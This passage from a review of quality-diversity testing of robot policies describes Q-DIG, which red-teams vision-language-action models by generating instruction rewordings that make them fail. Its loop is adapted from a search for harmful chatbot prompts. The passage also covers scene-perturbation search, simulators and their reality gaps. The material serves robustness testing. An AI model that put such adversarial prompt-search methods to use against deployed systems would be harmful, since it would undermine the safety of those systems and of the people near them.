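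### Near-perfect scores on familiar scenes

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Developers take a network already trained on pictures and text and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The models in the two studies are GR00T N1.6 from NVIDIA, π0-FAST and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, and OpenVLA-OFT, which builds on an open-source model.

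Researchers usually test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured average success rates of 97.1 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and 96.9 per cent for π0.5. *Beyond Which* (2026) reports 99.6 per cent for a newer model on two of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the test scenes are almost the same as the training scenes. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up. The arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

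Fang and colleagues ran the models with no instruction at all. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Group of tasks | OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, without | π0.5, with instruction | π0.5, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 83.2 | 98.8 | 68.2 |
| Object | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 56.6 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 10.0 | 98.0 | 10.2 |
| Long | 94.5 | 85.0 | 92.4 | 71.6 |

In the Goal group, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so a robot that always did the same task would succeed 10 per cent of the time. In the other groups, a robot could largely tell the task from the scene.

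Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO that moves objects, changes tasks, rewords instructions, and alters the look of objects and rooms. The model in *Beyond Which* succeeds in 62.2 per cent of these tests, but an overall score doesn't show whether a model fails every test of a particular kind. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that OpenVLA scores 52 per cent overall even though it solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks.

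### Rewording an instruction until the robot fails

In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) look for accurate instructions that a robot fails to carry out. For example, a robot may succeed at "push Coke can" but fail at "gently nudge the soda can!" Models are sensitive to wording partly because they are trained on so little variety in phrasing. LIBERO has one instruction per task, and DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, has at most three per recording.

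In Q-DIG, a scenario is one sentence, and the archive has eight cells, one for each style of wording:

- step-by-step instructions,
- uncommon vocabulary,
- a tone meant for a human listener,
- vague adverbs such as "carefully",
- needless detail about the movement,
- wordy phrasing,
- slang,
- references to senses the robot may not have.

Five of the styles come from earlier work. The researchers added the other three after looking at instructions that had made robots fail.

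If p is the share of rollouts in which the robot succeeds, the objective is

p · (1 − p).

This score is highest when the robot succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Srikanth and colleagues chose it because searching for the highest failure rate tends to produce sentences that nobody would use or that no longer describe the task. The disadvantage is that an ordinary sentence on which the robot always fails scores as low as one on which it always succeeds. Success rates of 20 and 80 per cent also get the same score.

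MAP-Elites makes small random changes to a list of numbers, but random changes to a sentence mostly produce nonsense. Q-DIG therefore uses GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and images, to write the changes. GPT-4o receives a picture of the starting scene, a stored instruction with its style, and a target style. It writes five sets of ten instructions, and the program keeps the set whose sentences differ most. The robot then tries each instruction in simulation, and GPT-4o classifies the instruction's style. Instructions of the same style compete for that style's cell in the usual way. Srikanth and colleagues adapted this loop from a search for harmful chatbot prompts and added the picture to GPT-4o's input.

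The Q-DIG experiments used LIBERO's Goal tasks, where the wording matters, and five tasks in another simulator, SimplerEnv. Because rollouts are slow, each search ran for only 3 to 12 rounds. In one archive, for the task of putting a bowl on top of a cabinet, each of the eight cells held an instruction with a success rate between 20 and 80 per cent.

The researchers compared Q-DIG with two other ways of writing instructions. *Rephrase* has a language model reword the original. *Embodied Red Teaming*, or ERT, shows the language model the instructions that caused the most failures so far and has it write more. On LIBERO, Q-DIG covered 97 per cent of the archive, Rephrase 36 per cent and ERT 33 per cent. The large difference is unsurprising, since only Q-DIG aims for the eight styles. The three methods produced about equally varied instructions, as measured by how many words and phrases the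 instructions share.

Forty people ranked instructions from the three methods by how human they sounded, with 1 as the best rank. Q-DIG averaged 1.67, Rephrase 2.10 and ERT 2.24, and Q-DIG's lead was statistically significant. When participants instead rated each instruction on a seven-point scale, Q-DIG was significantly better than ERT but not significantly better than Rephrase.

### Training on the new wordings

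Srikanth and colleagues then fine-tuned the robot models without recording any new demonstrations. They divided the 50 demonstrations of each task among nine instructions (the original and eight generated ones) and kept two generated instructions for testing. The table gives average success rates (%) on LIBERO over the original instruction and six test instructions per task, two from each method.

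| Model | No added wordings | Rephrase | ERT | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.9 | 55.8 | 87.3 | 82.1 |
| π0.5 | 76.8 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 33.9 | 42.5 | 36.8 | 49.4 |

Training on Q-DIG's wordings improved all three models but worked best only for GR00T, whose success rate on the original instruction still fell from 77.0 to 64.8 per cent. In SimplerEnv, where the researchers fine-tuned only OpenVLA-OFT, success rose from 37.0 per cent to 52.2 with Q-DIG, 54.3 with ERT and 60.5 with Rephrase. These results are good evidence that training on varied wordings usually helps, but they only weakly support the claim that an archive is the best way to choose the wordings.

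To run a test on a real robot arm, the researchers built a simulated copy of the scene, ran Q-DIG there, and gave the arm the resulting instructions. The project page, *Red Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, has the exact wordings, two of which are paraphrased here.

| Instruction | Real arm | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Push the coke can (original) | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
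| "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container" | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Locate the coke can, reach for it, touch it and push it gently | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| A chatty request to move "the coca cola beverage container with some force" | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Five short steps, from moving towards the coke can to pulling the arm back | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The simulation predicted fairly well which instructions would cause trouble. The two instructions with the most failures call the can a "beverage container", while the two long-winded ones that say "coke can" worked well. The robot may therefore have had trouble with the object's name, which the eight styles don't capture, rather than with the style of the sentence. Four sentences are too few to be sure, but changing only the name in each would be an easy test.

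After fine-tuning on other generated instructions, the arm succeeded 7 times out of 10 on the "aluminum beverage container" instruction, up from 0. This is a clear improvement even with so few trials. The increase from 8 to 9 on the instruction to push gently could easily be due to chance.

### Changing the scene and keeping the words

In each of LIBERO's Spatial tasks, the robot has to pick up a bowl that the instruction identifies by its position, such as the one next to the plate. Srikanth and colleagues avoided these tasks because the models could solve them from the images alone. Zhao and colleagues used them for Q-DEG, which tests whether the models still work when the images change.

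A scenario in Q-DEG is a list of 25 numbers. Ten give the positions of objects on the table, six give the camera's position and angle, and three give the lamp's position. The other six set the colour of the table background and of reflections. A solver repairs scenes that no longer match the instruction, for example by moving the bowl back towards the plate.

The robot tries each scene four times, and the objective is the share of attempts that fail, except that a scene scores zero if all four fail. Zhao and colleagues used this rule because they wanted scenes at the edge of what the model can do and needed successful rollouts to train on later.

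With only four rollouts, this rule discards many scenes by chance. If the robot's true success rate in a scene is 10 per cent, there is about a two in three chance that all four rollouts fail. The rule also steers the search away from the most consistent failures. A robot that always reaches for the same wrong place fails all four rollouts, so the scene scores no better than one in which it always succeeds.

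### Measures from inside the network

The earlier studies mostly used measures that people had chosen, such as the distance between two bottles. Q-DEG instead takes its measures from the tested model's *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer of a neural network to the next. It records them at the start of each rollout, in the last layer before the network produces actions, and averages them over the four rollouts. These averages show how the model represents the scene before the arm has moved. Zhao and colleagues reason that scenes with different activations will give the model different kinds of experience.

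π0.5 has 1,024 of these numbers, π0-FAST has 2,048 and OpenVLA-OFT has 4,096, far too many for a grid. The researchers shorten the list with *principal component analysis*. If two activations always rise and fall together, a single number can stand for both. The analysis looks for the weighted sums of activations that vary most from scene to scene. For each task, the researchers ran it on 32 sample scenes and kept the top two sums, or principal components, as the measures. The resulting archive has 100 × 100 cells, and the search uses CMA-MAE.

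This saves the tester from guessing which properties of a scene affect the model. But the two axes, like DeepTheia's measures for image classifiers, have no names. The two components capture only about half of the variation in the activations, and that half may reflect something that hardly affects the robot's success, such as the colour of the table. Because the measures come from the start of the rollout, two very different failures can share a cell if their scenes produce similar activations at first.

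Some independent evidence suggests that activations are related to failure. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used an image-editing model to alter photographs of a robot's workspace, then measured how far the robot's activations moved from those for ordinary photographs. From these distances alone, they predicted success rates under twelve changed conditions. The predictions differed from the results of real trials by an average of 10 percentage points for one robot policy and 19 for another.

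### What 3,200 rollouts found

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two other searches. One varied the 25 numbers at random around their usual values, and the other used CMA-ES to look only for high failure rates. Each search had 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes, and the researchers counted the scenes in which the robot sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded.

All three searches found hundreds of such scenes. CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG for π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but its scenes were more alike. Random variation stayed close to the usual scene and seldom made the two stronger models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, fail. Q-DEG's advantage was clearest with π0.5, the hardest model to make fail, where it found more scenes than CMA-ES even though CMA-ES searched only for failures. Zhao and colleagues think that unusual scenes helped Q-DEG find others. They measured variety with a separate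 image network, so Q-DEG's lead in variety doesn't merely reflect the measures that guided its search.

Drawing all 25 numbers at random from their full permitted ranges mostly produced scenes so strange that the robot failed every time. Only 179 scenes counted for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. Random sampling rarely produced scenes that were only moderately hard, much as it had rarely produced very steady users in the joystick study.

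### Learning from its own successes

In *self-imitation*, a model trains on its own successful rollouts. For each scene with mixed results, Zhao and colleagues kept the shortest success. They added some of the original training data so the model would not forget the usual tasks. They held out 20 per cent of each search's scenes for testing. The table shows success rates in per cent before and after fine-tuning on Q-DEG's scenes.

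| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual LIBERO tasks | 96.80 → 89.60 | 96.20 → 93.80 | 98.40 → 95.60 |
| From random variation | 29.15 → 48.73 | 56.25 → 78.13 | 77.38 → 88.09 |
| From CMA-ES | 27.90 → 29.82 | 45.75 → 75.79 | 54.98 → 58.00 |
| From Q-DEG | 54.83 → 56.13 | 47.19 → 69.13 | 38.03 → 81.81 |

π0.5 gained nearly 44 points on Q-DEG's scenes, but much of that gain doesn't depend on Q-DEG. Training on scenes from random variation raised its success on the same test from 38.03 to 61.82 per cent, and training on scenes from CMA-ES raised it to 70.45. Training on Q-DEG's scenes therefore added about 11 points more than training on those from CMA-ES. Before this training, the model was also at a disadvantage, because the search had picked the test scenes for their effect on it. A different model of equal ability would probably have done better on them.

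Averaged over all four rows, π0.5 scored nearly the same with Q-DEG's scenes (80.88 per cent) as with those from CMA-ES (79.14 per cent). The evidence for variety is stronger for OpenVLA-OFT, which averaged 79.21 per cent with Q-DEG, 70.10 per cent with random variation and 64.83 per cent with CMA-ES.

π0-FAST improved by only 1.3 points on Q-DEG's scenes, which could be chance, and lost 7.2 points on the usual tasks. It did gain almost 20 points on the randomly varied scenes, so the training had some effect. The other training sets were worse for this model. Success on the usual tasks fell to 68.60 per cent after training on random variation and to 82.60 after CMA-ES.

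### Where the gripper went

To test the training outside LIBERO, Zhao and colleagues used π0.5 on a real Jaco arm with two tasks, grabbing the bowl in the centre of the table and grabbing the one next to the plate. The model learned each task from 40 simulated demonstrations. They then ran each search for 832 rollouts in simulation and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each search's successes. The base model got the same amount of extra training, but on the original demonstrations. Each version had 20 trials per task on the real arm, and a trial counted as a success if the gripper closed around the rim of the right bowl within three minutes.

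The researchers marked where the gripper ended up in each trial. Failures by the base model and the copies trained on scenes from random variation or CMA-ES often clustered in one place. When told to grab the bowl next to the plate, the base model often went to an empty area to the upper right of that bowl, while the CMA-ES copy often ended up to the bowl's lower right. The copy trained on Q-DEG's scenes reached the bowl more consistently. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the less robust models had overfitted to spatial patterns in their training data.

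The misses could cluster even if the arm wasn't heading for a remembered place. If the real camera stood at a slightly different angle from the simulated one, the model might look for the bowl correctly and still misjudge its position by the same amount each time. Two versions missed in different directions on the same robot, which makes the camera alone a less likely explanation. Their training differed, so it must have affected where they went, but two networks could also respond differently to the same camera error.

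Moving the bowl while keeping the camera and instruction the same would distinguish between the two explanations. The cluster should move with the bowl if the arm is aiming at the bowl and missing, but stay where it is if the arm has learned to go to a fixed place.

### Moving the object and changing the request

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran this kind of test in simulation with six models, including the three that Zhao and colleagues had used. They swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the models almost always went to the place where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but closed its gripper on the right object in 42 of 200 rollouts.

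To test whether the arm went to the old place because of the scene or the instruction, the researchers also left a scene unchanged and requested a different object in it. Suppose that in training the butter was always on the left in one scene, and the milk was always on the right in another. In the test, the robot is told to pick up the milk in the butter scene, where the milk is in the middle. A robot that repeats the scene's usual task reaches to the left, one that has linked the word "milk" to a place reaches to the right, and one that locates the milk reaches for the middle.

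OpenVLA-OFT and two smaller models repeated the scene's usual task. π0 and π0-FAST went to where the newly requested object had been during training, as did π0.5 in most rollouts. These three models respond to the instruction but mostly use it to choose where to go.

Zhang and colleagues then examined two routes inside π0.5 by which the instruction influences its movements. On the image route, the network combines the object's name with the picture and can locate the object. On the direct route, the part of the network that produces movements uses the words without the picture. The researchers blocked one route at a time and counted how often the gripper closed on the moved object. They left out cases in which the object stood at another object's training place, because the arm might have gone there by repeating a movement learned in training.

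| Version of π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 |
| Image route blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

So π0.5 can locate a moved object to some extent, but a learned link between the name and a place often overrides this ability. With the objects in their usual places, the model reached the right object in 199 of 200 rollouts even without the direct route. Ordinary tests can't reveal the conflict because the name and the image lead to the same place. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised success with moved objects from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent without new training.

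These results make a learned position the most likely explanation for at least some of the clusters on the real arm, which π0.5 also controlled. They don't prove this, because Zhao and colleagues trained their copies on other scenes and didn't block either route.

Familiar objects, as well as remembered places, can mislead these models. Fang and colleagues gave three models new instructions in familiar scenes, then removed the object that the robot had handled there in training. The gripper then touched the requested object in 64.4 per cent of rollouts, up from 39.0 per cent. Removing the familiar object should have made little difference if the arm had only been following a remembered path, so the models must also have been responding to the sight of that object.

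Singh and Kanjilal blame the training data. People recorded all 50 demonstrations of a LIBERO task in almost the same layout, so a model can learn the place instead of the object. They trained a much smaller model on more than 130,000 demonstrations with rearranged scenes and gave it a list of the objects' positions. On LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects and changed tasks, it succeeded 55 per cent of the time, while the best earlier model on the benchmark's leaderboard averaged 11 per cent. When they shuffled the positions in the list but left the camera images correct, its success on ordinary tasks fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent, which shows that it was using the positions. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the varied scenes and how much from the list.

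Q-DEG's scenes also vary the objects' positions, which may be why training on them helped the real arm. But its rule for scenes with four failures excludes those in which the model always goes to the old position. A few demonstrations in such scenes, by a person or another program, would fill this gap.

### Edited images, altered objects and generated video

Q-DEG needs a physics simulator with the right objects in it, and building one can take months. The image-editing method of Majumdar and colleagues needs only photographs, and it can reveal surprising weaknesses. A robot that had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations succeeded about 65 per cent of the time. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut this to about 10 per cent, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. The method correctly predicted that the table height would matter more. Training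 on new data from the three conditions in which the method predicted the worst performance made the robot two to seven times as successful in them. However, the tester has to list the conditions in advance, and the method does not simulate what the robot does after the first image.

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, change the object's shape. Their search bends a simulated bottle or USB plug slightly and keeps the versions that cause the most failures. It has no archive, so it may return many similar shapes. On a real arm, the altered shapes cut success from 90 per cent to as low as 22.5 per cent, and training on a shape brought success back to as much as 90 per cent. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made simulated mugs and pots heavier, as if they were full. Most of the six models lifted them as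 before and succeeded less often. Neither Q-DIG nor Q-DEG varies shape or weight.

A video model can replace the simulator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) trained Google's video generator Veo to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each movement. They edited the starting image, let the robot's policy act in the generated video, and had people judge the result. Compared with more than 1,600 real trials, the system's predictions ranked eight versions of the policy accurately but underestimated their success rates.

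The researchers also used the videos to look for unsafe behaviour. When the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, the gripper touched a person's hand next to the block. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was still lying on it. Both failures happened again when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props. When the instruction named an unfamiliar object, such as a pink brush, the robot often went for a familiar one, such as a banana, which is similar to what Fang and colleagues found.

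Generated videos can be wrong. In one, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards plausible failures that ordinary generation often misses. This makes rare accidents easier to find, but it also makes them look more common than they are, so a tester still has to check on a real robot whether they happen.

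## What the cases share and where they differ

In all nine quality-diversity searches in the table, the tested policy stayed the same while the search varied the conditions the policy faced.

| Tested system | What the search varied | Objective | Measures | Main surprise | Reproduced outside the simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick arm | Bottles, user's path | Delay | Distance between bottles; variation or rationality of the input | Arm stays at the nearer of two bottles in a column although the user steers well | Some scenarios, on a real arm with a person at the joystick |
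| Robot cook | Kitchen layout | Mostly good team performance | Division of work, or fluency | Layout alone can leave one cook with all the work | Partly: 27 people played in twelve kitchens, and three of five differences held |
| Path planners | Map | Computing time, or robots that miss their goals | Number of obstacles; local pattern | A planner that solved 99% of the benchmark fails in narrow corridors | No |
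| Labelling robot | Boxes | Delay | Distance and wrong guesses, or path length and waiting | Team is slow even when the robot guesses correctly | Four scenarios, on a real arm with a scripted person |
| Lane-keeping network | Road shape | Distance outside the lane | Pairs of road and driving measures | Failures in cells where the car had managed every training road | No |
| Simple driver in recorded traffic | One vehicle's steering and acceleration | Collision or closeness | Steering change; time and direction of impact | One recorded turn leads to crashes on either side of the car | No |
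| Football agent | Positions of players and ball | Regret | Ball's position; rival | Own goals | No, and not in full matches either |
| Instructed robots (Q-DIG) | Wording | Mix of success and failure | Style of wording | Robot that pushes a "coke can" fails with a "beverage container" | Yes, four generated instructions on a real arm |
| Instructed robots (Q-DEG) | Objects, camera, light, colours | Share of failed attempts | Two components of the model's activations | Gripper often ends up at the same wrong place | Seen on a real arm, but not in the generated scenes |

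Only three of the nine groups tried generated scenarios on a real robot, and only the kitchen study let people respond as they liked.

### How much the diversity search adds

Several groups compared their search with random sampling, and some also compared it with CMA-ES used only to find high scores. The next table shows the result of each study's best diversity search divided by the result of the alternative, so 1 means no advantage.

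| Test | Yardstick | Against random sampling | Against CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, three scenes | QD-score | 5.3 to 6.6 | 3.4 to 4.0 |
| Joystick, distance and rationality | QD-score | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Joystick, distance and variation | QD-score | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Labelling, distance and wrong guesses | QD-score | 1.8 | not compared |
| Labelling, path and waiting | QD-score | 1.4 | not compared |
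| Kitchens, fluency | Different kitchens | 1.1 | not compared |

The two joystick rows help explain why the numbers differ so much. MAP-Elites filled about the same share of the archive in both tests, but random sampling filled less than half as much in the first test as in the second. The size of MAP-Elites' advantage therefore depended mostly on how much the random scenarios bunched together under the chosen measures.

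In other comparisons, quality-diversity search had little or no advantage. Random sampling did nearly as well as it did on *Super Mario Bros.* levels with eight yes-or-no measures. DeepJanus found failures in about as many cells as illumination search on two of three road maps, and CMA-ES found about as many failing scenes as Q-DEG for two of three robot models.

The QD-score also favours these algorithms because they optimise it. When CMA-ME ranks candidates by Δ, it ranks them by how much each would add to the QD-score. Random sampling and CMA-ES do not use the measures, so a low score for either partly reflects the choice of metric.

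Bhatt and colleagues defend the QD-score with an example from the joystick task. Their surrogate searches found failures with a nearly perfect user and bottles far apart. MAP-Elites found none of these, so a designer with only its archive would not have known about them. This is a good argument for using the score to compare two searches that fill the same archive. It is a weaker argument that a designer learns more from an archive than from a list of failures found by CMA-ES, because a fuller archive may still contain the same few faults repeated many times.

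The searches can be compared more neutrally by how much a robot improves after training on what each one found. Zhao and colleagues also trained π0.5 on its successes in scenes drawn uniformly from the full permitted ranges, without a search. Averaged over the four sets of test scenes, this version succeeded in 75.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 79.1 per cent after training on scenes from CMA-ES and 80.9 per cent after training on scenes from Q-DEG. The differences are small, even though one of the four test sets came from Q-DEG. But uniform sampling produced no successes for π0-FAST to train on. A search is most useful when nearly all random scenarios are too hard, or nearly all are too easy, for the tested system.

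None of the nine groups reports a blind comparison of the searches. Developers could replay fifty failures from each search without knowing which search had found them, and count the separate causes.

### Surprises that no measure described

In some cases, a measure led directly to the unexpected finding. In the labelling task, one scenario was slow despite few wrong guesses, so wrong guesses could not explain the delay. Examining low-fluency scenarios revealed kitchens with long corridors, and the sharpness of a road's tightest bend distinguished the roads the car could handle from those it could not.

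By contrast, no measure recorded how the bottles in a column lined up. The other archives also had no axis for a cook holding a fourth onion, a footballer shooting at the wrong goal, or an unfamiliar name for a can. These failures raised the objective, so the searches found them, and people recognised them by watching replays.

The search can easily discard such a failure. The version of MAP-Elites that Fontaine and Nikolaidis used replaces an elite only with a scenario that scores higher, so the first time-out to reach a cell stays there until the end. Suppose 40 cells each allow two causes of a time-out, and the more common cause accounts for 95 per cent of the time-outs the search finds. If the cells are independent, the chance that all 40 elites show the common cause is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because the search makes new scenarios by changing old ones,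 and the changed copies tend to fail in the same way.

To fix this, Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend working in rounds. A tester runs the search, replays the worst elites, looks for a feature they share, turns it into a measure and searches again. For the column, the new measure could be the angle between the two bottles as seen from the robot's hand. This angle is close to 0 when one bottle stands behind the other, and about 7 degrees when they stand side by side, 5 centimetres apart and 40 centimetres from the hand. An archive with angle and distance as its axes would show how closely the bottles must line up for the arm to get stuck. After changing the program, the designer could rerun the same search to see whether the failing region had shrunk or only moved.

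Published studies contain parts of this loop. The Q-DIG researchers chose some of their styles after inspecting failures, and Samvelyan searched again after repairing a language model. But Fontaine and Nikolaidis did not report a second search with the alignment measure they proposed. The loop is also limited because a tester can only write a measure for something that has already appeared in at least one replay.

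### Why grids fail with many measures

If every round added a measure, the archive would soon be too large to fill. With ten intervals for each of eight measures, it would have 100 million cells, and a search with 10,000 simulations could fill at most 0.01 per cent of them. Nearly every new scenario would land in an empty cell, so scenarios would rarely compete for the same cell and the search would do little to favour severe failures over mild ones.

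A common alternative fixes the number of cells in advance. The program spreads, say, 10,000 centre points over the possible measure values and assigns each scenario to the nearest one. This keeps the archive small but makes the cells very wide. If each of k measures runs from 0 to 1, an average cell has a volume of 1/10,000, and a cube of that volume has sides of length

(1/10,000)^(1/k).

A typical cell spans 0.01 of the range of each measure when there are two measures, 0.1 when there are four, 0.32 when there are eight and 0.56 when there are sixteen. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, point out that when cells are this wide, small changes to an elite seldom lead to another cell, so elites no longer work as stepping stones.

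Learned measures, as in DeepTheia and Q-DEG, are one way to address the problem. But compressing a network's activations into a few axes discards information, which may include what distinguishes one cause of failure from another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a method without a grid could use all the activations.

### Soft QD

The method they have in mind is Soft QD, which Hedayatian and Nikolaidis presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It has no cells. Each solution, which in testing would be a scenario, works like a lamp that lights up the space of measures around it. The worse the failure, the brighter the lamp, and the light fades with distance. If scenario n has objective fₙ and measures mₙ, the brightness at any point x is

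v(x) = maxₙ fₙ · exp(−‖x − mₙ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how far the light reaches. The *Soft QD Score* is the integral of v over the whole space. As σ approaches zero, it becomes proportional to the ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid.

With a single measure and σ = 1, two scenarios that each score 100 have a Soft QD Score of 251 if their measure values are the same, which is no more than one of them would have alone. The score rises to 422 if they are 2 apart and 490 if they are 4 apart, and it approaches 501 as the distance grows. A second failure therefore adds more the less it resembles the first, with no sudden jump at the border of a cell. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) likewise criticises hard cell borders because the measures are continuous.

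The integral is too hard to optimise directly, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis use a lower bound. For two scenarios, the greater of two brightness values u and w equals u + w minus the smaller one, and the smaller one is never more than √(uw). Integrating this gives, apart from a constant factor,

f₁ + f₂ − √(f₁f₂) · exp(−‖m₁ − m₂‖² / 8σ²).

With more scenarios, the bound adds all the objectives and subtracts one such term for every pair. The algorithm, SQUAD, uses gradient ascent to increase this bound over a fixed number of solutions. The sum pulls them towards higher objectives, and the subtracted terms push similar ones apart. To save time, SQUAD computes the subtracted terms only between each solution and its nearest neighbours.

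On a standard mathematical function with four measures, two archive methods did slightly better than SQUAD. With sixteen measures, SQUAD had the highest QD-score, although its lead over one of those two methods was not significant. In a harder test, the algorithms generated pictures of a film-noir detective that differed in seven ways, such as pose and facial expression. SQUAD's QD-score was 2,550, compared with 390 for the best archive method.

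The researchers did not test SQUAD on scenario generation, and it cannot directly replace the current algorithms because it requires information about how the objective and the measures change when a parameter changes slightly. Nikolaidis notes that simulations of interacting agents usually don't provide this information. A surrogate model can estimate these slopes, but in the labelling task a search that used the estimates did no better than one without them. Testers would also lose the list of cells in which to look up a combination of conditions, though they could easily sort the finished scenarios into a coarse grid.

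### Tests that are not valid

An archive is only useful if its scenarios are fair tests. The best evidence on how often generated tests are unfair comes from work on image classifiers. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examined images that five generators had produced and a classifier had mislabelled. Automated checks accepted 84 per cent of these images as valid, meaning recognisable as something the classifier is meant to classify. The researchers also asked 220 people to judge validity, and the automated checks agreed with them 78 per cent of the time.

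A recognisable image can still be an unfair test, because changing the image may also change its correct label. Each generator started from a picture with a known label, such as a 5, and changed it until the classifier gave it a different label. If people now see a 1 and the classifier also labels it 1, the classifier is right. For photographs of house numbers, people still saw the original digit in an average of only 38 per cent of the valid images, and in 9 per cent with two of the generators.

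Automated checks also rejected valid images and accepted invalid ones. They rejected all but one of the house numbers from DeepJanus, which was also a rival generator in the lane-keeping study, although people could recognise 61 per cent of those they agreed on. They accepted every image from another generator, trained on everyday objects, although people judged that four in ten showed no real object. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, 2021) found that invalid tests can inflate measures of how thoroughly a network has been tested. An archive could have the same problem, because an invalid scenario fills a cell just as a valid one does.

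In robot tests, the correct action corresponds to the label. If the instruction mentions the bowl next to the plate but the search has moved that bowl across the table, no action is correct. Q-DEG uses repair to guard against this, and the kitchen and labelling-task searches use it to guard against unusable layouts. The recorded-traffic search had only loose limits, so some of its cells may contain impossible manoeuvres.

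### Failures that stay in the simulator

A system may still fail a valid scenario only because of the simulator. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish *false alarms*, which are simulated failures that don't happen in reality, from *false confidence*, when real failures don't show up in simulation. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in automated driving. Only 61 reported measurements for more than one of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, so there is little evidence about which differences change a test's result.

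Simulators often disagree. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which three lane-keeping systems failed, including the DAVE-2 design from the DeepHyperion study. They then replayed the roads in other simulators. On average, only 47 per cent of the failures found with one simulator also occurred in the others. When the search ran every road in two simulators and favoured roads on which both agreed, the share rose to 70 per cent.

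The choice of simulators mattered, and no pair was best for every system. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99 per cent of failures were confirmed for DAVE-2, but only 25 per cent for a system that also uses planned waypoints. Agreement between simulators doesn't prove that a failure is real, because all three may simplify the same thing. Still, *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), which compared two industrial simulators, argues that a result that can't be reproduced in a second simulator is unlikely to be reproduced on a real road. It also suggests choosing objectives that depend little on how a particular simulator models its sensors.

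The same test can give different results when it is repeated in the same simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 per cent of driving tests, depending on how failure was defined, passed on some runs and failed on others. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes in tests of a mobile robot, including rounding in the physics engine, message delays and variation in the neural network's speed.

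Two studies directly compared simulations with tests of real vehicles. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a full-size car and a pedestrian dummy on a test track. The car turned right while the dummy crossed, stopped and then continued. The search varied when the dummy started, how far it moved before stopping and how long it stayed still. Of eight track runs based on simulated failures, five were unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of the runs based on scenarios that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were safe on the track. Runs based on simulated failures were therefore about nine times as likely to be unsafe, although this estimate comes from few runs of one type of encounter.

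The other comparison is less reassuring. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems on a small car that drove around obstacles indoors. One system was a single neural network that steered by camera, and the other had separate modules and a depth sensor. In *mixed reality*, the real car drove while a program added virtual objects to its sensor data. The table shows how many runs failed.

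| Test | Simulation | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard track | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard track | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The first row shows a false alarm, and the next two show false confidence. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. Its failures therefore came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy.

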